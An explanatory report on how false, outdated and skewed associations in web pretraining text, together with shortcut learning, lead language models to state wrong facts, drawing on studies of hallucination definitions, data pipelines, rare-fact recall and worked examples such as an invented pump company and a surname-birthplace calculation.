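# How false associations in web training data become factual errors in language models

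## What are extrinsic factual errors and spurious correlations?

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, using patterns learned from a very large collection of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Much of what they output about the world is correct, but some is false, such as a wrong birthplace, a prize for a writer who never won it, or a chief executive who left years ago. The false statements read just like the true ones. Researchers usually call such errors hallucinations, a word that covers several different faults. This report is about errors that start in the training text, where some claims are false, others are out of date, and a few famous facts take up far more of it than many obscure ones.

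### Tokens, parameters and pretraining

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about what the Bank of Canada will do with interest rates, where the next token might be "raise" with probability 0.6, "cut" with 0.3 or "hold" with 0.1. These probabilities describe how similar sentences tend to continue in the model's training text, and are not an economic forecast.

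Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model that turn its input into those probabilities. A large model has billions of them, and pretraining is the stage that first sets them. The training program feeds in passages from the pretraining corpus, a huge body of mostly web text, and compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next. It computes a penalty, normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. In the example, the penalty is −ln 0.6 (about 0.51) if the passage went on with "raise" and −ln 0.1 (about 2.30) if it went on with "hold". The penalty doesn't depend on whether the passage is true. The program shifts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

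Developers add later stages, such as fine-tuning on particular tasks and training on human feedback. But the model's general language ability comes mainly from pretraining, according to Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025) in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, and so do most of its facts. The model has no separate table of facts, so it answers closed-book questions, which it must answer without documents or search, using the same parameters that produce grammar and style.

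### How developers build a web corpus

Most large corpora begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model, is a convenient example because it gives document counts for each step of preparing the data. Its developers started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, the last from December 2024. Crawling collects pages without checking their accuracy, so the archive can contain hoaxes as well as corrections.

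Next, software extracts the main text from each page, removing code, menus and advertisements. The choice of tool greatly affects how much text is kept. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) compares a naive extractor, which yielded about 100 billion tokens per crawl, with a more selective one that yielded 45 billion. Extraction can also lose the publication date, which bears on whether a statement is true. *CORTEX* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing pipelines do not retain this date, so a sentence in the present tense may reach the model with no indication of when it was written.

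The Olmo developers then applied rule-based filters to remove spam and adult sites on a blocklist, documents that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and anything not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents. The blocklist may also remove some unreliable sites, but a well-formatted document with false claims would pass the other rules.

Removing duplicates cut Olmo's collection much further. Exact matching took it from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion, near-duplicate matching to 9.8 billion, and a final pass over repeated passages to 9.7 billion. Exact matching also made a large cut in *CuraWeb* (2026), from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. Deduplication changes exposure, which is how often an entity or fact appears in the corpus. If a thousand sites copied a false story word for word, only one copy remains, but a thousand rewritten versions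 would largely survive. A common true story likewise keeps most of its lead over a rarer one if each page words it differently. The Olmo developers kept the most recently crawled page from each cluster of near-copies, but that page can still be an old article.

The quality filter in Olmo 3 is a small classifier trained to separate good examples from a sample of ordinary web text. The good examples are instruction-and-answer data, chatbot conversations and answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The classifier's score therefore measures how closely text resembles a helpful explanation, and a clear, confident explanation can score well even if it is wrong. Truth has some indirect influence, because developers often choose between filters by training small models on the filtered text and testing them. Gowtham and colleagues compared classifiers this way, using benchmarks that include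 school-style knowledge questions. Such tests can help developers choose a better corpus overall, but they don't identify which sentences in it are false.

After filtering, developers decide how much of each source to use, and may repeat documents with high quality scores. Web pages make up 76.1% of the final Olmo 3 mix of about 6 trillion tokens. Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up 0.04%. Their text was copied in March 2023, 21 months before the newest web pages.

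Gan and colleagues compared the features of several well-known pipelines and found that C4 and DCLM did not address factual accuracy, while FineWeb and Nemotron-CC captured it only in part. In their own pipeline, large models give sample documents a score that takes accuracy into account, and a much smaller model learns to imitate that scoring. This comes closer to checking whether a document is true, but it still relies on language models' judgments about text.

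Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) took a more direct approach in *AutoData*. They had a model count the incorrect factual claims, reasoning steps and reasoning errors in each document, and let an automated search use those counts to select training data. The best recipe scored 0.95021 bits per byte, a measure of how well a small model predicts held-out text, where lower is better. The best recipe that used only perplexity, a quick-to-compute measure of how predictable a document is, scored 0.95037, so the extra gain from the counts was tiny. Random selection averaged 0.95181 with a spread of 0.00077. The held-out text came from the same web corpus, and a model scores well by predicting that text whether or not it is true, so the result doesn't show that removing false claims is useless.

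*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) used a language model to check 10,000 real documents from a filtered training corpus for factual errors. The model found errors in 1.81% of them and none in 66.74%, and judged that the question did not apply to the rest. If that error rate held for the 3.15 billion web documents in the Olmo 3 mix, about 57 million of them would contain an error. The true figure may well be higher, because a model trained on similar text will tend to miss errors it would make itself.

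### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

The usual terms for these errors come from research on summarization. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked annotators to compare one-sentence summaries with 500 BBC articles, and found unsupported content in more than 70% of the summaries. They called an error intrinsic if the system had misused material from the article, as when one system called Sadiq Khan, a candidate in the London mayoral race, a former mayor. They called an error extrinsic if the system had added material that wasn't in the article, as when another gave the politician Zac Goldsmith the first name Nigel.

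*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) extended the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic to other kinds of generated text. In its intrinsic example, a summary dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021, but the article gives 2019. In its extrinsic example, the summary adds that China had begun clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article neither confirms nor contradicts. On this first definition, "extrinsic" means *not verifiable from the source text*, so an extrinsic statement can be true. One system in the summarization study correctly added that the mayoral election was in 2016, although the article never mentioned the year. But over 90% of the extrinsic additions in that study were wrong. The systems were small by present standards, so this rate is weak evidence about current ones.

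The definition works less well when there is no source text. Every answer to a closed-book question would count as extrinsic, right or wrong. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines an extrinsic hallucination as output *inconsistent with the training data*, such as a description of a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist. Under this definition, output is not a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, or if it was correct when the training data ended. For example, a model whose data stop in September 2023 may give Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. *HalluLens* classes that as a problem of "factuality", which it treats separately from hallucination.

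The two definitions can classify a falsehood repeated from the web differently. *HALoGEN* (2025), a study that traces models' errors back to their training text, gives the example of a corpus that contains both accurate news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy sites that claim he was born in Kenya. Suppose a model summarizing an article about Obama's years in the Senate adds that he was born in Kenya. This is an extrinsic error by the older definition, because the article doesn't mention his birthplace. It may not be a hallucination under the HalluLens definition, since some pages in the corpus support it.

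Bang and colleagues define hallucination by the training data partly because deciding what is true requires an outside authority, which can be hard to find and is sometimes contested. Invented answers and outdated facts also need different remedies. A model that declines to answer when unsure will invent less, but it needs new information to correct an outdated fact. Their definition can be hard to apply, however, because it requires knowing what was in the training data, which developers of commercial models seldom publish. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) also defines hallucination by the training data, and uses the older model GPT-J because that model's corpus is open and has a known end date. HalluLens draws its questions from Wikipedia on the assumption that most models trained on it. *How Do Uncertainty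 Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes this as a documented approximation.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) offer a way to reconcile the definitions in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. They argue that each definition covers claims that are false according to a particular reference, which can be an article, a database or the world itself. The rest of this report uses the world as the reference. An *extrinsic factual error* is a false statement about the world that comes from what the model learned in training, not from misreading text it was given. One of Liu and colleagues' examples fits this definition. When asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and given no documents, a model answers Haruki Murakami, but the winner was Jon Fosse.

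Under this usage, the Kenyan birthplace is an error, and so is Tokyo if the question is asked after the 2024 Games in Paris, but the correct addition of "2016" is not. The HalluLens definition would be a poor fit for studying false associations from the web, because it would not count many of them when the model had learned them well.

### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

Co-occurrence is the appearance of two names or terms in the same document or passage. It is often a good guide to facts. For example, "Paris" often appears near "France" because Paris is in France. But co-occurrence does not show how two things are related. Murakami's name has appeared near "Nobel Prize" in years of press speculation about whether he would win, and those articles can be accurate even though he has not won.

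A spurious correlation is an association that is frequent in the training text but does not determine the right answer in the case asked about. The association can be strong and have a real cause. For example, most people with Italian surnames in a body of text may be Italian, but a particular person with an Italian surname may be Argentine. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, describe a related effect of skewed text, in which models prompted in Arabic supplied ravioli, whiskey and the name Roseanne where Arab foods, drinks and names would have fitted better.

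A shortcut is a rule, based on a spurious correlation, that a model uses instead of the fact or reasoning a question requires. Finding a spurious correlation in the training text does not prove that the model uses it as a shortcut. For example, a corpus may strongly link a surname to a country, but the model may still answer from a person's actual biography. To show that a model relies on a shortcut, researchers have to change the correlation and see whether the answers change, or examine the model's internal workings.

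They also need a way to tell how well a warning signal, such as low confidence, picks out the errors. The common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen correct answer, with ties counted as half. Suppose three errors have warning scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two correct answers have 0.5 and 0.2. The error scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means every error scores higher than every correct answer.

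### Three routes to the wrong chief executive

Corvane is an invented company that makes industrial pumps. Hanna Voss founded it and chairs its board but has never been chief executive. Marta Lindqvist was chief executive from 2006 to 2023, when Daniel Osei took over. If asked "Who is the chief executive of Corvane?", a model with a training cutoff of December 2024, meaning its training data contains no later text, could answer wrongly in several ways.

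Some false associations come from false text. Suppose a business directory lists Paul Reyes, a company's finance director, as its chief executive, and other directories reword the entry. A model trained on these entries learns the error and repeats it. Removing duplicates from the training data would catch exact copies of the entry, but not all the reworded ones.

Some errors come from text that was once true. Seventeen years of articles call Lindqvist the chief executive, and each was correct when it was published. Without their dates, these articles count as much in training as the newer pages about Osei. If the model answers "Lindqvist", its answer is stale, meaning that it was once correct but no longer is.

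**True but skewed text** can lead a model to a factual error. Suppose 10,000 pages mention Corvane. Of these, 6,000 also name Voss, always correctly as founder or chair, and only 400 name Osei, the chief executive. At many companies, the person named most often alongside the firm is its chief executive. A model could learn that rule from other companies, apply it to Corvane and answer "Voss" when asked who the chief executive is, even though no page in the corpus contains that claim.

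Now suppose that the user supplies an article about Corvane's quarterly results that names no executives, and the model's summary adds a chief executive. The definitions sort the possible names differently:

| Name added | What the corpus contains | Extrinsic for Maynez and colleagues and Ji and colleagues | Extrinsic for Bang and colleagues | Extrinsic factual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osei | True, current pages | Yes | No | No |
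| Reyes | False pages that name him | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lindqvist | Pages that were once true | Yes | No | Yes |
| Voss | True pages that call her founder or chair | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A perfect fact-checker could delete the Reyes entries, and publication dates would help with Lindqvist. Neither would help with Voss, because there is no false or outdated sentence to remove. In real cases, the causes of an error can also overlap. Lindqvist's long tenure left far more pages than Osei's first two years, so her name is both outdated and overrepresented, and we can't tell from the wrong answer alone which of the two caused it.

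## Why does next-token training learn shortcuts?

A shortcut could lead a model to name Hanna Voss as Corvane's chief executive. Training can produce shortcuts like this whenever they make the next token easier to predict. Researchers found similar shortcuts in image classifiers and small language models years before chatbots became popular.

### Cows, grass and the word "not"

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many apparently separate failures of neural networks were symptoms of one problem. They defined shortcuts as rules that do well on standard tests but fail in harder conditions. One of their examples is an image classifier that recognized cows on grass but not on a beach. Most cows in photographs stand on grass, so detecting grass usually gave the right label. Their main language example is BERT, an early language model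 tested on picking the correct line of an argument. It could beat chance by detecting the word "not", and its accuracy fell to chance when other researchers removed such cues from the test.

Ordinary testing tends to miss shortcuts. If the test photos come from the same collection as the training photos, they also show cows on grass. To detect a shortcut, a test needs cases where the correlation doesn't hold, such as cows on beaches or companies whose best-known figure is not the chief executive. A model that relies mostly on the shortcut could score well on a factual benchmark with few such cases.

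Later models still relied on shortcuts. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) asked models whether one sentence followed from another. When they added an irrelevant phrase such as "and green is not red" to the second sentence, GPT-4's accuracy dropped from 85.6% to 54.3%. The evidence on whether larger models are more prone to shortcuts is mixed. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues concluded that they are, as did Song, Li and colleagues (2024) in their survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*. But on one set of sentences where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, Llama 2 scored 25.4% with 7 billion parameters, 0.8% with 13 billion and 34.9% with 70 billion, while GPT-4 scored 80%. All of these models are now several generations old.

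Song and colleagues trace some shortcuts to words that often occur together in pretraining text. For example, a model that reads "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99" may label Gates as Microsoft's founder, although the sentence only describes a visit.

### What a surname is worth in bits

Training favors such rules because they lower the penalty for giving the correct token a low probability. With a base-2 logarithm, this penalty is measured in bits and rises by one bit each time that probability halves. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) trains models on invented biographies and measures their knowledge in a similar way, using the penalty on the words that give a person's birthplace, university or employer.

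Suppose an invented country has 100 equally common birth cities, and every surname has a home city. A person's surname determines their birth city with probability ρ = 0.9, the correlation strength. Otherwise, the city is drawn uniformly from all 100. That draw can also land on the home city, so someone called Tarrow comes from their home city, Millhaven, with probability 0.9 + 0.1/100 = 0.901. Each of the other 99 cities has a probability of 0.001.

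A model that guesses blindly gives every city a probability of 1/100 and pays log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, per person. A model that has learned only the surname rule pays 0.15 bits for each person who fits it and 9.97 bits for each exception. Its average penalty is

0.901 × 0.15 + 0.099 × 9.97 ≈ 1.12 bits.

The rule therefore removes 83% of the penalty before the model has memorized anyone's birthplace. Storing a surname's home city takes only 6.64 bits and, if 50 people share the surname, saves about 276 bits. Memorizing one person's exception saves at most 10 bits.

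| Correlation strength (ρ) | Probability of the home city | Average penalty with the surname rule | Penalty for each exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 4.28 bits | 7.64 bits |
| 0.9 | 90.1% | 1.12 bits | 9.97 bits |
| 0.99 | 99.0% | 0.15 bits | 13.29 bits |

A stronger correlation increases the penalty for each exception but makes exceptions much rarer, so learning them reduces the average penalty by less. Exceptions add 3.8 bits to the average penalty when ρ is 0.5, about 1 bit when it is 0.9, and 0.13 bits when it is 0.99.

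Training stops strengthening the rule once the model's probability matches how often the rule holds in the data. Suppose 901 of 1,000 people called Tarrow come from Millhaven, and the model gives Millhaven a probability p for each of them. Training on each person who fits the rule raises Millhaven's score in proportion to 1 − p, and training on each exception lowers it in proportion to p. The increases and decreases balance when p is 0.901, because 901 × 0.099 equals 99 × 0.901.

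For a Tarrow who never appeared in training, the model thus gives Millhaven a probability of about 90%. This matches the true share of such people who come from there, 90.1%, so the model is calibrated. But if the software always picks the most likely city, the answer is wrong for every exception. Sampling cities according to their probabilities would raise the error rate from 9.9% to 18.8%, because it would sometimes give the wrong city for people who do come from Millhaven. The model's confidence doesn't help to find the errors either, because every unseen Tarrow gets the same 0.901. Confidence therefore has an AUROC of 0.5 among them.

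### Why exceptions lose out

A model can memorize exceptions in its training data, and the penalty for each one then falls from about 10 bits toward zero. But its capacity is limited. *CASCADE Your Datasets for Cross-Mode Knowledge Retrieval of Language Models* (Zhou and Zhang, 2025) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li that models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, or about one bit for every 430 tokens of the 6-trillion-token Olmo 3 mix. The estimate depends on training conditions, but a model of this size clearly can't store everything in its training data.

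Repetition also matters, because one training step changes the parameters only slightly and an obscure person's birthplace may appear on a single page. In their memorization experiment, Zhou and Zhang repeated each item 8,192 times to meet the 1,000-exposure requirement from Allen-Zhu and Li's work. Few private individuals are mentioned nearly that often, while most other Tarrows in the corpus reinforce the surname rule. Even a memorized exception may be hard to recall because of overshadowing, in which a more frequent fact with similar wording suppresses it.

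Training methods also tend to favor simple rules. Geirhos and colleagues note that the usual penalty for classifiers encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. In the surname example, each person who fits the rule already adds only 0.15 bits to the penalty, so learning more about these people would reduce it very little.

An older experiment on images shows how this preference can lead to memorization. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell whether people in celebrity photos had blond hair. Few of the blond people were men, so gender was a useful but unreliable clue. The smallest network had an error rate of 25.6% on new photos from the group it handled worst. The largest networks classified every training photo correctly, but their error rate on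 new photos from the worst group was above 60%, even though training gave the rare groups extra weight. The large networks had apparently used the unreliable clue for most photos and memorized the exceptions, which did not help them classify new photos of blond men.

Sagawa and colleagues explained this by counting how many examples a network has to memorize under each solution. In one simulation with 3,000 examples, a misleading feature matched the label 90% of the time, so a network that used it had only 300 exceptions to memorize. The genuine feature was much noisier and would have left more exceptions to memorize. When they used equal numbers of matching examples and exceptions, larger models no longer did worse on the exceptions. Removing most of the common photos from the celebrity data also worked. Large networks trained on the remaining 3.4% had an error rate of 15.1% on the group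 where they did worst.

This is only suggestive evidence about language models, which don't usually train until they get every example right. The image networks also had a better rule available, because hair color is visible in the photo, whereas a birthplace often can't be worked out from other information. If an unseen Tarrow was born outside Millhaven, a model can't work that out from the surname, and it can avoid a false statement only by expressing doubt.

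### Facts that appear only once

Some facts have no useful pattern. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses birthdays as its main example. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

One argument links the errors a model makes when generating statements to the errors it makes when judging them. A model that assigns probabilities to statements can also sort valid statements from invalid ones, by checking whether each probability is above some threshold. If it sorts them poorly, it will generate errors at a rate of at least about twice its sorting error. No model can tell true from false birthdays for people whose birthdays never appeared in its training data, so a model that keeps producing dates for them must make mistakes.

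To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing. The share of a sample made up of items seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in a corpus are about people whose birthdays appear only once, roughly 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will be about people whose birthdays aren't in the corpus. The facts seen once indicate how many others are missing, but they aren't necessarily the ones the model gets wrong.

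The formal result is a lower bound on the error rate, which holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

s is the share of the N training examples whose fact appears exactly once, E is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for birthdays), and δ measures miscalibration. With s at 20%, the bound is about 18% minus δ for 100 million examples and about 8% minus δ for one million. The simple version, "at least 20%", therefore works best for very large collections.

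The argument depends on calibration. A model could avoid all errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would predict its training text badly and δ would be large. Ordinary pretraining tends to keep δ small, because rescaling some of the model's probabilities would reduce the penalty if δ were large. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), an empirical follow-up by Miao and Kearns, treats the relationship between rare facts, calibration and errors as a qualitative guide rather than an exact forecast.

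The bound leaves out much of what matters for false associations. It assumes that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates in practice because models repeat falsehoods from their training data, but they don't analyze this formally. The bound also assumes that each answer is random and independent of the others, which rules out surnames that predict birthplaces. With no pattern to follow, a model's guesses may scatter over many dates, as DeepSeek-V3's did. A model that learned the surname rule would answer "Millhaven" about 90% of the time, and repeated sampling would make the answer look reliable.

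The bound also explains little about errors on well-documented facts. In an earlier version of the argument, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on facts that tend to appear more than once. The invented corpus names Daniel Osei on 400 pages, so this theory gives no reason to expect a wrong answer about Corvane's chief executive. If a model names Voss anyway, something else must explain the error, and a shortcut is a good candidate.

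### Shortcuts in format and grammar

Names are not the only cues that models pick up. A model may also tie a fact to the kind of text in which it learned it. Zhou and Zhang took passages from Wikipedia, removed a fact from each and asked GPT-4o to fill the gap. They also had GPT-4o rewrite each passage as a bedtime story with the same gap, and ran each version 100 times. Accuracy was much lower for the stories in all three of the examples they present:

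| Missing fact | Accuracy in Wikipedia form | Accuracy in story form |
|---|---|---|
| Composer Masayoshi Soken's birthplace, university and degree subject | 48.0% | 25.9% |
| Singer Khalil Fong's first four albums | 93.3% | 62.0% |
| Job and employer of writer Ted Chiang's father | 78.3% | 28.5% |

Chiang's father is a professor at Stony Brook University, but in one story GPT-4o called him an engineer at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. There are only three examples, though, and the bedtime-story format may encourage the model to invent details. The rewriting also changed the words surrounding the answer. Soken studied chemistry, but the story left the blank for his degree in a sentence about his blossoming passion, after a passage about his love of music. GPT-4o answered "music composition", and the surrounding words may have misled it more than the story format did.

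A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. Zhou and Zhang trained a small model on Wikipedia text and simple stories, inserting 32 random token sequences into each source, with no sequence appearing in both. They then gave the model the opening tokens of a sequence at the end of a new passage and measured how well it predicted the rest. The opening tokens were different for every sequence, so they were enough to identify it whatever the format. But the model still did worse when the passage was in the other source's format. After 16 passes through the data, its average score for story sequences inside Wikipedia text was roughly equivalent to a 22% chance of completing 100 tokens correctly, compared with almost 100% inside stories.

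Mixing the formats helped, but it took many copies. Copying half of the sequences into the other source 2,048 times each raised the equivalent chance for the other half to about 80% or more. That half had never appeared in the new format, so the model seems to have learned more generally that format doesn't matter. However, random tokens are a crude substitute for facts, and real facts already appear in many kinds of text.

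Models can also use grammar as a cue. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" but also answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with a similar grammatical pattern.

The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on pairs such as a place and its country, using a different grammatical pattern for each type of relationship. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of the pairs correctly in their usual pattern but only 40% in a pattern from another type of relationship. When the researchers replaced the key words with near-opposites, so that a sentence denied the connection, the model still gave the paired name 93% of the time. The effect mostly disappeared with nonsense sentences, where accuracy was 13%, so the Paris example is not typical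 of this experiment.

The wrong answers often fit the borrowed pattern. After "There is a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding", one model wrote "province" where the expected answer was "Spain", which is hardly a false statement about Catalonia. Shaib and colleagues deliberately used vague wording, so grammar was one of the few clues to which relationship a sentence was about. The experiment shows that grammar can influence a model's answer, but it is weaker evidence that grammar causes factual errors.

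Shaib and colleagues found similar drops in released models. On a task of labeling the sentiment of short posts, GPT-4o's accuracy with reworded instructions was 69% for familiar patterns and 36% for others. A pattern counted as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with the original wording. Close rewordings of failed instructions would probably fail too, so some of the gap may be ordinary sensitivity to phrasing. The researchers call the GPT-4o results speculative because they could not confirm that GPT-4o was trained on the dataset the instructions came from. They did not test reasoning models.

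### When is a useful correlation spurious?

The surname rule may not be a fault. Geirhos and colleagues point out that many shortcuts come from natural relationships, such as cows standing on grass, and that the choice of intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". If a model didn't use surnames, its loss would return to 6.64 bits per person, and it would contain less information about the country.

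For surnames, this objection is largely right. Millhaven is the best available answer to where a Tarrow was *probably* born. The correlation becomes spurious when the question is where Anna Tarrow was born, because her surname doesn't determine the answer. Whether a correlation is spurious therefore depends on the question. But if Anna was born in another city, "Anna Tarrow was born in Millhaven" is false regardless of the question, even if it was a sensible guess.

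The objection is much weaker for format. The bedtime-story format offers no evidence about who employs Ted Chiang's father. Zhou and Zhang summarize a distinction by Joshi and colleagues between features that are irrelevant to an answer and features that matter but can't determine it alone. Format is usually irrelevant. The word "not" matters because it can reverse the meaning of a sentence, but it can't show which side of an argument is right. Grammar is a mixed case, because the form of a question often indicates what kind of answer the user wants.

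Removing every such correlation would therefore remove useful knowledge. With surnames, much of the problem is that the model states a probability as a fact. Biographies usually state a birthplace without saying "probably", and a model trained to continue them will tend to do the same. The model's probabilities include the 9.9% chance of error, but a user who sees only the finished sentence can't see it.

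## Do counts in the training text predict which facts a model gets wrong?

If training favors whatever is common, a model's errors should depend on how often each fact appears in its training text. Researchers can check this for open models whose training text is public. Their counts help test two claims that people often confuse. One is that models learn rare facts poorly. The other is that models wrongly answer with a name because it often appears alongside the subject of the question.

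In the Corvane example, 400 pages name the chief executive, Daniel Osei, and 6,000 name the founder, Hanna Voss. If the model gets the answer wrong because Osei's name is rare, it needs more pages about him. If it gets the answer wrong because Voss's name is so much more common, deleting some of her pages would help too, even with no new pages about Osei. An experiment that only adds or removes pages about Osei can't separate the two explanations, because both predict that accuracy will rise or fall with the number of those pages.

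### How researchers count

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted documents using entity linking, in which software matches each mention of a person, place or thing to a database entry. A plain text search would miss nicknames and mix up people who share a name. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante Alighieri and Florence. Linking five corpora took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

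A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. Kandpal and colleagues read one counted document for each of 300 trivia questions. About 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question, another 27% had some relevant information, and 40% had none. A count of 100 may therefore include only about 33 documents that state the fact.

The number of documents that mention both the question's entity and the answer's is still a better predictor of accuracy than the count for either entity alone. Among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, the single-entity counts no longer predicted accuracy.

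### Rare facts

Researchers use the term "long-tail knowledge" for facts that appear rarely on the web, but the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) finds no agreed definition. Some researchers identify it by counting mentions, while others use the term for subjects that the web covers thinly, such as local law, rare diseases or the history of places with few digitized records.

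Kandpal and colleagues found early evidence that document counts predict a model's accuracy. They tested BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, on closed-book trivia questions. Its accuracy rose from 25% on questions with about 10 relevant training documents to above 55% on those with about 10,000.

To test whether the documents caused the difference, the researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a web corpus called C4. They then chose 100 questions from each band of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on the rest. The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It changed little on those that had few, most of which the first model had already got wrong.

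The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. That slight decline is unlikely to explain the large drop, so the result is good evidence that relevant text helps a model learn a fact. It isn't evidence about whether names that often appear alongside a subject cause errors, because the researchers deleted support for the correct answers and left the rival names alone.

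Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, using Wikipedia page views instead of document counts. They created about 14,000 questions from database entries and used each subject's monthly page views as a stand-in for how often the web discusses it. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, an open model with 20 billion parameters scored 16% and a much larger version of GPT-3 scored 19%. Larger models did better mainly on questions about popular subjects.

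The two groups disagreed about how much model size helps with rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily with size, but so slowly that BLOOM would need more than 10^18 parameters, over five million times its actual size, to match people on rare questions. Mallen and colleagues found that larger models did almost no better on rare facts than smaller ones.

Newer models have done far better than either result suggested. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and whether they could recall them. A fact counted as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the original passage up to that point. It counted as recalled only if the model could also answer four questions about it without the passage. Two of these ran in the usual direction, such as where Oasis played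 its first gig, and two ran in reverse, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025, stored almost all of the facts, but recalled fewer of the rare ones:

| Facts from Wikipedia pages with | Stored | Stored facts recalled directly | Stored facts recalled after reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fewest views (bottom 20%) | 94.5% | 63.3% | 83.4% |
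| The most views (top 20%) | 99.5% | 84.6% | 95.9% |

Multiplying the first two percentages in each row shows that the model could directly answer questions about roughly 60% of the rare facts and 84% of the popular ones. The gap remains, but in the largest models it comes mostly from failing to recall stored facts. Small models still fail to store many facts in the first place. Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of the facts with 1 billion parameters and 23% with 27 billion.

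"Rare" is used loosely in this test, however. Every fact comes from Wikipedia, which developers tend to include in training and which other sites copy. The test doesn't cover much rarer facts, such as a private person's birthplace that appears on one obscure page.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, looked further into the tail. They asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from broad fields with millions of publications to narrow ones with fewer than 50, and checked the references against databases. They then fitted this formula to 16 models:

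quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Because P and S enter as logarithms, each tenfold increase in either one adds a fixed amount inside the brackets.

Model size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation in quality. In a linear version of the fit, ten times as many publications raised quality by about 0.08. Within the Llama family, ten times as many parameters raised it by about 0.22. This supports Kandpal and colleagues' view that size and frequency both matter. But a topic with more publications also gives a model more real papers to name, so repetition may not be the only reason models do better on it. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate the two effects.

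### Across languages and during training

Most of these studies tested finished models. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested copies of one model, OLMo-7B, saved during its training. They used 1,197 facts in 12 languages and counted how many documents in the model's open training corpus, Dolma, contained both the subject and the answer of each fact.

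The relationship between how often a fact appeared in the training text and how well the model recalled it was weak after about 41 billion tokens but strong by about 125 billion. In the last copy tested, after 1.7 trillion tokens, the logarithm of a fact's count had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled it, where 1 would be a perfect straight line.

That correlation describes success rates at different frequencies. Predicting whether the model would recall an individual fact was much harder. For each language, Liu and colleagues found the count that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't. Using that count as a cutoff gave the right prediction for 82% of the English facts, but the model answered about 80% of the English questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done almost as well. In Spanish, the best cutoff was right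 only 60% of the time.

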